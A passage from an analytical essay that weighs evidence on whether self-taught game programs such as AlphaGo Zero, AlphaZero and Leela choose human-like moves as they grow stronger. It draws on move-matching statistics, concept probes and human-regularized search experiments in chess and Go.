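Their figures give this reading only limited support. After three days, the self-taught network was 5.3 percentage points behind the human-trained one at predicting human moves. After a longer run with a larger network, the gap was only 3.0 points. If the program had become stronger by moving further from human play, the gap should have grown. Some gap is also unsurprising, because the human-trained network was trained only to predict people's moves and game results.

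That network learned from amateur games and matched 60.4% of moves in amateur games it hadn't seen, so one trained on professional games might have beaten 54.3%, though probably not by much. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested a newer human-imitating network from the KataGo project, which can take the year of a professional game as an input when predicting its moves. It matched 52.1% of professional moves from 2014 and 2015, and 55.5% from 2025. The positions were again different, but a self-taught network that matched 51.3% isn't far behind.

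Both readings could be right. In a game where each player makes 100 moves, a gap of three percentage points is three moves, and three much better moves can easily decide a game of Go. So a program could have an important strategy of its own and still agree with professionals almost as often as a program trained to imitate them, because the average doesn't measure how much the remaining disagreements matter.

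The rise from 49.0% to 51.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from two runs that differ in both network size and training time, so we can't tell which mattered. Silver and colleagues give no error bars, and nobody knows how much the figure would change if they repeated a run with a different random start.

These were also raw networks, so they can't test claim B. Silver and colleagues rated the 40-block network with and without search, alongside the earlier versions of AlphaGo:

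| Player | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 | |

The raw network that matched 51.3% of professional moves was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that KataGo's latest network at the time also played below superhuman level without search, at the strength of a weak professional, and became superhuman only with more than about 128 simulations per move. Nobody has published how often the full, superhuman AlphaGo Zero chose professional moves.

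Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a program can become stronger without choosing human moves more often. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same 2 million self-play games, then combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Using a more modern type of layer made the network better at predicting professional moves and added over 600 Elo to the program. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around another 600, but made the network slightly worse at predicting professional moves. Part of that second gain came from speed, because a single network runs faster and leaves more time for search. More accurate estimates of who would win also contributed.

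The self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained one. Their mean squared error was 0.177 for the 20-block network and 0.180 for the 40-block one, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. The 40-block network's longer training run had raised its agreement with human moves but did not reduce this error.

### Leela, Stockfish and amateur chess players

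The chess evidence covers more versions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided their Lichess games into nine test sets, one for each 100-point band of player ratings, with about 500,000 positions in each. They tested eight versions of Leela from different points in its training and 15 versions of Stockfish that differed in how many half-moves ahead they could look (the depth). At that time, Stockfish judged positions by rules that human experts had written.

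The paper reports the best accuracy each selected version reached on any of the nine test sets, and which players it matched best. It also reports how often each pair of programs chose the same move. The last column below shows how often each version agreed with Stockfish at depth 15, the deepest setting in the test.

| Version | Best accuracy | Players matched best | Same move as Stockfish, depth 15 |
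|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100s | 23% |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100s | 28% |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100s | 35% |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400s | 40% |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900s | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900s | 45% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900s | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900s | 63% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900s | 69% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900s | |

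Leela's agreement with people rises with each stronger version and shows no sign of levelling off. The table gives each version's best result, so the rows compare Leela with different groups of players. This matters little, because each version matched human moves at nearly the same rate across all nine groups.

The numbers in the Leela versions' names come from Leela's internal rating system. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that these ratings aren't comparable with Lichess ratings, and use them only to rank the versions by strength. So the name Leela 1600 doesn't mean that version was as strong as a human rated 1600, and the table can't show when Leela became stronger than the players it was predicting.

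Searching deeper makes Stockfish much stronger, but it matched human moves less often at depth 5 than at depth 1, and depths 11 and 15 were almost level. *Introducing Maia*, the Maia Chess project's own summary, reports that very weak Stockfish predicts human moves better than moderately strong Stockfish. It describes the weakened versions as normal Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in. Greater strength therefore doesn't automatically bring a program closer to human moves, because how it gets that strength also matters.

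### Did Leela search?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't say whether Leela searched in these tests, or how much, but they do say that Maia chose its moves without search. The project's code repository, *maia-chess*, turns search off by limiting the engine to one position per move. Running Leela the same way would have been natural, since both use the same engine software, but the repository's instructions concern Maia and don't show how Leela was run.

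The meaning of the last step in the table depends on whether Leela searched normally or played as a raw network. Elsewhere in their paper, McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a Leela rating of 3000 superhuman. If Leela searched normally, it went from somewhere near the level of the best humans to beyond it as its rate of choosing human moves rose from 40.2% to 46.0%, which would be some evidence for claim B. If it played as a raw network, even the strongest version may have been weaker than a top grandmaster, in which case the whole rise would support only claim A.

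Search could have raised or lowered the figures. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that it made Maia worse at predicting human moves, while *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that it made human-trained networks better at this in both chess and Go.

### How much of the rise is shared skill?

Here, Stockfish's choice at depth 15 serves as the best move in the agreement model. This standard is imperfect because many positions have several good moves and Stockfish is sometimes wrong, but the data include no better one.

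By this standard, Leela's weakest version found the best move 23% of the time and its strongest found it 47% of the time. The 1900-rated players found it 41% of the time. With four plausible mistakes per position, the model predicts that agreement between Leela and these players would rise from 21% to 27%. The reported agreement rose from 26% to 46%, so on these assumptions skill alone accounts for 6 of the 20 percentage points.

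That estimate is probably too low, because the model assumes that Leela and the human find good moves independently, but both find the easy ones. In the extreme case, where the human had also played every extra Stockfish move that Leela learned to find, shared skill would add 24 points, more than the whole rise. Shared skill could therefore explain anything from about a third of the rise to all of it, and only a count by individual position could narrow that range.

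In games between 1900-rated players, Leela 3200 chose the human's move in 46.0% of positions, and Stockfish at depth 15 did so in 41.1%. So in at least 4.9% of positions, Leela and the human chose the same move and Stockfish chose a different one. This minimum doesn't depend on the model. It assumes that Leela matched the human every time Stockfish did, so the true share is probably larger. Some of these moves may be shared mistakes, but others will be good alternatives to Stockfish's move, or correct where Stockfish was wrong.

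The comparison with Stockfish at depth 5 supports the same conclusion. Depth-5 Stockfish and Leela 3200 each chose the depth-15 move 47% of the time, but Stockfish matched people's moves 35.4% of the time and Leela 46.0%. Leela is almost certainly the stronger player, so many of its departures from Stockfish's depth-15 choice must be good moves, and they also seem to be moves that people like.

The three weakest versions of Leela matched the 1100-rated players best. This departs from the model, in which any program that does better than random guessing should match strong players more often than weak ones, because strong players are right more often. All the Stockfish versions in the table did match strong players more often. The weak versions of Leela show the same preference in their agreement with Maia, which comes in versions trained on players of different ratings. Leela 2200 agreed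 with the Maia trained on 1100-rated players in 48% of positions and with the one trained on 1900-rated players in 45%. For Leela 3200, the figures were 57% and 63%.

These differences are small, but shared skill can't easily explain them. They suggest that a half-trained Leela shared some habits with weak human players and lost them as it improved. Limiting Stockfish's depth didn't produce such habits.

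Leela 3200 matched Maia 1900's moves slightly more often (63%) than those of its own earlier version, Leela 2700 (62%), and much more often than those of Stockfish at depth 15 (47%). This comparison may overstate how human Leela's play is. Maia predicts the move that players of a given strength are most likely to choose, so it leaves out individual players' slips and odd choices, which makes its moves easier to match than any real person's. It also has the same kind of neural network as Leela, and the shared design may give them similar quirks. If Leela was playing without search, neither it nor Maia was looking ahead, while Stockfish was.

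McIlroy-Young and colleagues also sorted positions by the quality of the human's move, measured by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning according to Stockfish at depth 15. Programs generally matched good human moves more often than bad ones. Shared skill would produce this pattern, since a position usually has only one right move and many wrong ones. Nearly every version of Maia matched human moves more often than every version of Leela at all levels of quality, including serious blunders. So self-play left Leela far from an accurate model of human error, even though its best version matched almost half of all moves.

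CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, tested versions of Leela from a single generation and found that the early ones matched human moves least. This also conflicts with the impression of commentators, who, the group mentions, found early generations of Leela particularly human-like.

### Measurements since 2020

Programs have become far stronger since then, but researchers have mostly stopped asking how often self-taught programs choose human moves. Instead, they train programs on human games, and these programs predict human moves much better. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* compared its program with Maia and GPT-3.5, but not with Leela or Stockfish. GPT-3.5, a language model not designed to play chess, matched 53.7% of human moves.

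In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing measurement. They designed a new kind of chess network and trained one version on human games and another on Leela's self-play games. The first, Maia-3, matched a record 57.1% of human moves. The second, used in the full Leela program, gained 105 to 112 Elo over an older network of similar size. They conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals".

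This is true of the design, but it isn't evidence for or against claim B. Maia-3 and the new Leela are separate networks with separate training data, and Maia-3 plays like people because it was trained on human games. Monroe and colleagues had a stronger Leela, a weaker Leela and a test set of 884,049 positions from human games, but they didn't report how often either Leela chose the human move.

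In their paper, a small network trained on Leela's games predicted Leela's own moves only 58.5% of the time, partly because Leela varies its play and partly because many positions have several best moves. Against that benchmark, 46% agreement between Leela and human amateurs is fairly high.

Carlson's *Matilda* provides more evidence, though mainly about what happens as the *human* gets stronger. The program predicts the moves of very strong chess players. It takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and uses a small extra network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson tested it on fast games from Lichess, after removing accounts that belonged to chess programs or that Lichess had marked as cheats. Removing them was essential because they produced between 76% and 98% of the moves in the raw data for players rated above 3000. Any cheats that remain would make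 humans look more like engines than they are.

Carlson's counts imply that players rated 2800 or higher chose Stockfish's top-ranked move of the 16 about 49% of the time, with Stockfish searching to depth 14. In the Maia study, the figure was 41% for players rated 1900 and about 36% for those rated 1100. The two studies used different versions of Stockfish, and Carlson kept most opening moves and moves made in a hurry, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, agreement with Stockfish rises with rating, as the agreement model predicts.

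Carlson also trained pairs of models that were identical except that one could use Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations reduced prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) by 2.3% for players rated in the 2800s, 5.1% in the 2900s and 9.6% above 3000. The largest improvement, 41%, came where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the human had played Stockfish's top move instead. When the human played something other than Stockfish's top move, the evaluations made the predictions slightly worse. Elite players seem to agree with engines mostly because they calculate well enough to find the same moves.

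In Go, Carlson used a small KataGo network to search each of the 16 moves that a human-imitating network rated most likely, and ranked them by expected lead in points. The implied agreement with professionals is about 33% for games from 2014 and 2015, and 36% for games from 2025. This is much lower than AlphaGo Zero's 51.3%, but the gap doesn't show that KataGo plays less like a human. When several moves are worth nearly the same number of points, small errors in the estimates decide which one ranks first, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network picked the move it rated most likely to be searched. The increase between the two periods may also reflect professionals learning from programs.

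The most relevant result for claim B comes from a check Carlson ran to see whether a quick search was good enough. He had Stockfish analyse the same positions at depths 14 and 21. Stockfish is probably stronger than any human in a fast game at either depth, but the two searches gave the same best move in only 67.8% of positions. When Carlson fed the deeper evaluations to a model trained on the shallower ones, the model's advantage over Maia-3 hardly changed for players rated between 2800 and 3000, but rose from 18.0% to 19.9% for players rated above 3000.

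This is weak evidence that a stronger superhuman engine is slightly closer to the very best humans and no closer to anyone else. The second figure comes from only 6,426 positions, and the test measures how useful the engine's evaluations are, not how often its first choice matches the human move. The model had never trained on the deeper evaluations, so their true benefit could be larger.

Claim B therefore has very little evidence behind it. There seems to be no published comparison of successive superhuman versions of Leela or KataGo on the same human games with search on. In the agreement model, if the human is right half the time, a program that improves from 95% correct to perfect agrees with the human only about two percentage points more often. But the uncertainty on Monroe and colleagues' test set is about 0.1 points, so testing a few generations of Leela on it would be enough to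 show a rise of that size, or a fall.

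## What self-taught programs learn, and in what order

Counting how often a program's moves match human moves can't show why the program chose them. Researchers have also tracked self-taught programs through training to see which ideas they learn and when, and have searched the networks for concepts that people use.

### Three days of Go

Silver and colleagues published games and corner sequences from different hours of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run.

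| Hours of training | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | Favoured a weak move in the corner |
| 19 | Showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 | Overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| 47 | Played the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Played a balanced game with several fights, decided by half a point |

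Life and death concerns whether a surrounded group of stones can avoid capture, and influence is the effect of stones on distant parts of the board. Human players usually go through the first stages in the same order, since capturing stones is easier to understand than the value of empty territory.

A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that professionals have worked out over generations. Silver and colleagues show five joseki that AlphaGo Zero found for itself. The longest run to more than ten moves, so they are unlikely to have arisen by chance. The researchers also plotted how often each came up during training, but a sequence can come up in self-play without being one the program prefers.

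The sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often are better evidence of how closely its play resembled that of humans. After 47 hours of training, the most frequent was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the third line from both edges. Professionals often played it too. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often, and by the end of training it was choosing several variations that human players had not known.

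This path fits claim A well. It also bears slightly on claim B, because the program still favoured a common human joseki 11 hours after it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. Its corner play seems to have become more human until some time after it passed human strength, and then somewhat less so. That resembles the rise and decline Olah expected for concepts. But a few corner sequences have little effect on an average over whole games, and the network that trained for 40 days matched professional moves slightly more often than the three-day one.

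Self-taught programs did not always learn in the same order as humans. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, which escapes by one point each time, and the chase zigzags across the board. The group survives if the chase runs into a friendly stone and dies if it reaches the edge. Human beginners learn this in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

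AlphaGo Zero's developers don't explain why it learned ladders so late, but its design probably accounts for some of the delay. Each layer of the network combines information from neighbouring points only, so it takes many layers to connect a ladder in one corner with a stone in the opposite one. The search has to follow the chase move by move, and each simulation adds just one new position. A person notices that the pattern repeats and traces the diagonal by eye. For a while, AlphaGo Zero probably understood influence and territory but misjudged ladders that a human beginner would have read correctly. This fault would barely affect its score on a move-matching test, because ladders decide few of the moves in a typical game.

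### Chess openings

AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings, but it didn't keep playing them all. Silver and colleagues selected the openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, then plotted how often AlphaZero played each one as it trained. The French Defence and later the Caro-Kann, two respected replies to the advance of White's king's pawn, largely disappeared from its games. AlphaZero could still play the openings it had dropped, and it convincingly beat Stockfish in matches that began from each of the 12.

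McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared the program's openings with those in human games going back to 1475. They retrained AlphaZero from several random starts, for a million steps each, and recorded the raw network's preferences during training.

Nearly all the early human games begin with the king's pawn, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero did the opposite, starting with no preference among White's 20 legal first moves and then narrowing them down. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each move's share of games or its probability. An entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2^*H* moves.

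| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Humans, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, trained (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |

The earliest human figure comes from only 135 games. AlphaZero's final figure is probably too high, because training adds random noise to its move choices and the network learns to imitate those noisy choices. Still, humans and AlphaZero seem to have approached a similar repertoire from opposite directions, which would be odd if human opening theory were mostly fashion.

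AlphaZero's opening preferences narrowed mostly in a short stretch of training. Until about training step 25,000, its preferences among first moves were nearly uniform. By step 60,000, it favoured the two most popular human first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. Over the same period, the total probability it gave to the four most familiar replies to the king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%.

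In one famous position the result depended on chance. The Ruy Lopez is an opening in which White's bishop comes out on the third move to put pressure on a black knight. Black's traditional reply is to challenge the bishop with the pawn on the edge of the board. The Berlin Defence brings out the other knight instead. Here is how four training runs, identical except for their random starting point, divided their probability between the two:

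| Training run | Berlin Defence | Edge pawn |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in theory between the two moves. A move-matching test in this position would still score two of these networks as human and the other two as inhuman, and which two would depend on the move the human in the sample had played. All four networks would be about equally strong, and none would be making a mistake.

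The date of the human games would also matter. People long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, but it became highly fashionable after the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik adopted it. The AlphaZero runs that preferred the Berlin did so soon after mastering the basics. If DeepMind had trained them before Kramnik took up the defence, experts might well have called this preference inhuman and a sign that the program still had something to learn.

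### Reading concepts from the network

McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, also tested whether they could find human concepts inside AlphaZero. They defined a concept as anything a short program can calculate from a position. Some are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others are scores defined by human experts that Stockfish 8 used in its evaluation, such as king safety or piece mobility. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own.

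The network has 20 layers, and each turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe estimates a concept from a layer's activations by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. The researchers fitted the weights on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that the probe would detect a concept already present in the network rather than compute it.

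For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success like this:

*r*² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A probe might succeed even if the network has learned nothing, so the researchers also ran probes on the board description alone and on an untrained network, and had probes predict random numbers in place of a concept.

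Many concepts became readable during training. For Stockfish's total evaluation of a position, *r*² was very low early on, started to climb after about 16,000 steps and passed 0.75 by step 64,000. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results. A disproportionate number of the concepts that could not be recovered were about pawns, perhaps because information about pawns is spread over many squares and the penalty on weights makes it hard to collect.

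The researchers then tried to predict the network's estimate of the result, *v*, from human concepts. Material mattered first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weight for each type of piece settled after 128,000 steps close to the value that chess books give beginners.

Kramnik formed a similar impression before he saw any of these measurements, by studying random samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps valued material well but underestimated attacks on its king. By 128,000 steps, in his view, the program evaluated attacks well enough that it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material.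 Many human players improve in a similar order.

He also thought that programs learn tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play (slow manoeuvring). In test matches, the version at 64,000 steps led the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones. The next doubling of training added 152 Elo in sharp openings and 123 in quiet ones. The gains differ little between sharp and quiet openings, and if positional skill came later, one would expect the second doubling to help more in quiet openings.

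A probe finds a correlation, so it can't show whether the network uses a concept when it chooses a move or has a different concept that usually gives the same answer. All the test positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply.

### Concepts that fade

In well-trained networks, a few concepts, including Stockfish's score for threats and two of its measures of material, were easiest to read from the early layers and much harder to read from the later ones. According to the 2022 journal version of the paper, as AlphaZero got stronger, the network's treatment of threats first grew closer to Stockfish's and later moved away from it.

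Olah's conjecture predicts this peak and decline, but McGrath and colleagues offer explanations that don't require AlphaZero to have outgrown the human idea of a threat. The network may use the information in an early layer and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A probe for a plain difference in piece counts did better in the later layers, so those layers still contained information about who was ahead. They matched Stockfish 8's values for particular pieces and threats less closely, but no grandmaster shares those values either.

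In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues infer from a similar pattern that a model becomes less human-like in its thinking as it becomes more capable, which is a much stronger conclusion. They studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search and learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not from self-play. They probed it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time in early layers, but usually only 50 to 65% in a late layer, where guessing would give 50%.

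Their evidence doesn't support that claim, because they compared early and late layers of a single network, not weaker and stronger networks. The last layers of any chess network have to turn an understanding of the position into a choice of move, and by then information such as the presence of a knight outpost may no longer be useful. Testing the claim requires running the same probes on networks of increasing strength. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero at successive stages of training, and most human concepts became easier to read from the network as the program improved.

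In a second experiment, Lomasov and colleagues used 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes fitted on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. An outpost is the same thing in both games, so the network's version of the concept seems to depend partly on familiar surroundings. Human experts also rely on familiar patterns, though the study didn't test any people.

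### Ideas missing from human games

Probes can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without reference to human ideas. They could explain some patterns in the early layers, such as a count of the enemy pieces that can reach each square, but not most of those in later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. In the 2025 journal version, superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as well as wholly new ideas.

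They started from AlphaZero's search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others, and there should be some reason for this in the activations. So the researchers looked for a list of weights, **v**, that gives the preferred line a score at least as high as a rejected line at every step:

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's activations at the same point in the preferred and rejected lines. When the preferred plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses. Many lists of weights satisfy these conditions, so the method uses the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. It also compares the preferred line with lines that branch off later, to make an accidental solution less likely.

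Most of these candidates were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took another AI system that lacked the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it improved faster at playing such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new by comparing the activation patterns from AlphaZero's own games with those from grandmaster games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

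The novelty test depends on AlphaZero's games containing something that human games don't. In two of the network's late layers, AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of activations than grandmasters' games, even though their board positions were less varied. This is some evidence of a difference, but the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may draw finer distinctions among the kind of positions it was trained on. A concept could also pass the test because it is rare in human games, even if the players knew it.

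In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to White's back row and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

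Finally, the researchers tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions. The players first tackled a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions with the same concepts, and then tackled new ones. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before it, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. In the journal version, the researchers write only that the results "suggest" an improvement, and four players are too few to support a much stronger claim. The improvement may also have a simpler explanation than learning the concepts, since a player who has just seen a series of surprising quiet moves may start to look for such moves in general.

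A concept that a grandmaster can learn from a few examples was probably never inhuman. Every part of the queen manoeuvre is familiar, since players often regroup their pieces and switch from one side of the board to the other. They failed to recognise that this was the moment to do it. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero developed its own associations and applies the ideas more flexibly.

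The study could hardly have found concepts more alien to humans than the ones it reported, because its first filter discarded every concept that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, and its experiment with grandmasters could succeed only with ideas that people can grasp. AlphaZero may have other concepts that nobody could learn this way. The results show that the best human players can learn some of what separates AlphaZero from them, but not how much.

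The queen example is awkward for claim C. Strong players would almost never choose the move, so it is inhuman by the usual definition, even though the players are the ones at fault. The move also might not stay inhuman for long. If grandmasters adopt such plans, as they adopted the Berlin Defence, AlphaZero's moves will match human moves more often without any change to the program.

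## Experiments that change the search, the goal or the training data

A program can get stronger through a better network, a longer search, a different goal or human games to learn from. Several of these changed together as Leela and AlphaGo Zero improved, so comparing their versions can't show which change affects human-likeness. Other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time, though most used programs that learned from people.

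### Adding search to human-trained networks

Maia plays the move its network rates as most likely for a human, without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a tree search of 10 simulations per move, it predicted human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurately. Adding more simulations did not change the accuracy further. The drop is probably because search finds better moves than the ones people played, and each of these counts as a wrong prediction.

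Jacob, Wu and colleagues found something different with the same Maia networks, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their search departs from human habits only when the gain is large enough. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a human plays move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the search's estimate of that move's value. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

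The first part is the average value of the moves chosen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. The solution is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*)·exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose humans play move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time, and the search values A at 0.50 and B at 0.60. The probability of B rises from 30% to 54% at λ = 0.1, and to 98% at λ = 0.02. If humans played B only once in a thousand games, its probability would be less than 1% at λ = 0.1 and about 13% at λ = 0.02. So this formula readily shifts the choice toward the better of two moves that humans often play, but gives little weight to a move they almost never play.

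Jacob and colleagues used this exact formula for the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go they used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which approximately solves the same problem with the divergence measured in the other direction, KL(τ‖π). In the example, that version gives the better move a probability of 55% at λ = 0.1 and 87% at λ = 0.02. It suppresses moves that people almost never play less strongly. At λ = 0.02, the one-in-a-thousand move would get about 80%, although a short search would probably never try it. Here λ is roughly *c*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of simulations and *c* is the constant that multiplies the search's bonus for moves the network considers likely. A large *c* keeps the program close to the human policy, and a longer search with the same *c* lets it move further from that policy.

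They ran 50 simulations per move with several values of *c*. The table shows the share of human moves matched and how often the program with search beat the same network without it, counting draws as half a win.

| *c* | Maia 1100: match | Maia 1900: match | Maia 1900: wins | Go network: match | Go network: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
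| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Each Maia network predicts the moves of players at the rating it was trained on, and the Go network, trained on professional games, predicts the moves of professionals. With *c* = 1, both Maia 1900 and the Go network won more than 90% of their games and still matched more human moves than they did without search. With *c* = 0.5, they were even stronger but matched fewer human moves than they did without search.

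Agreement therefore rises and then falls as these programs get stronger, the same pattern Olah expected for concepts. But the fall comes from letting the programs move further from the human policy, not from reaching any particular level of play. None of these programs was close to superhuman, and AlphaZero has no human policy to stay close to.

Search settings may explain part of the difference between the two findings about Maia. Earlier work on Maia used a standard engine's search settings, as Jacob and colleagues point out, and engine developers choose those settings to win games. The table shows that a search with too little weight on the human policy makes prediction worse, by 3.7 points for Maia 1100. The original test found a larger drop of 5 to 10 points, so something else probably contributed. One possibility is the value a search gives to moves it hasn't tried yet, which varies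 between programs. This value could matter a lot with only 10 simulations, because most legal moves remain untried.

A little search probably helps predict human moves because people look ahead too. The best search setting gained only 0.2 points for players rated 1100 but 1.1 points for those rated 1900. For the 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. Search also helped more when a Maia network predicted players stronger than those it had learned from. A modest search seems to change a weaker player's moves in much the way improvement does, which is a reason to expect claim A to hold for more than trivial moves.

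### A large gain in strength with almost no change in agreement

Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, learned from 91 million online chess games. It predicts both the move a person would make and how long they would think first. One version averages 50 simulations per move but searches more where it predicts a person would think longer. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie and Maia in 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. They wanted Allie to match each opponent's level.

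| Version of Allie | Human moves matched | Average gap from opponents' rating | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 Elo | 2136 |
| 50 simulations on every move | 55.9% | 80 Elo | 2318 |
| Search adapted to thinking time | 55.9% | 49 Elo | 2528 |

Adaptive search added almost 400 Elo to Allie's strength against the strongest opponents, but agreement with human moves across the test set rose by only 0.2 points. One reason is that the improvement in agreement came among players rated 2300 or higher, who are a minority of the test. The other is that a few blunders often decide games at this level. Without search, Allie lost pieces in ways that strong players don't, but mistakes that happen once or twice a game barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of moves. Several generations of Leela could therefore match human moves equally often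 and still differ greatly in the moves that decide games.

One opponent of the adaptive version wrote that it made human mistakes, while weakened Stockfish made absurd ones. But the players knew they were facing a program, and other players complained about its blunders late in the game.

### Strong networks without search

Another way to gain strength is to improve the network until it needs less search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the 270-million-parameter chess network that Lomasov and colleagues later probed for concepts. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move. The network learned to predict these 15 billion evaluations, and it plays the move with the highest predicted evaluation. Its training data did not show which moves the humans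 had chosen.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign when they are losing, so the network doesn't have to finish those games, and that programs exploit its tactical mistakes more effectively. The two groups of opponents also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

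They also ran a tournament among programs, with ratings comparable only within the tournament:

| Program | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | |

Without search, Leela's network was over 500 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's and less than 200 Elo weaker than AlphaZero with search. Among the networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations, larger ones were also stronger. Ratings rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million, but doubling the parameters to 270 million added only 40 points.

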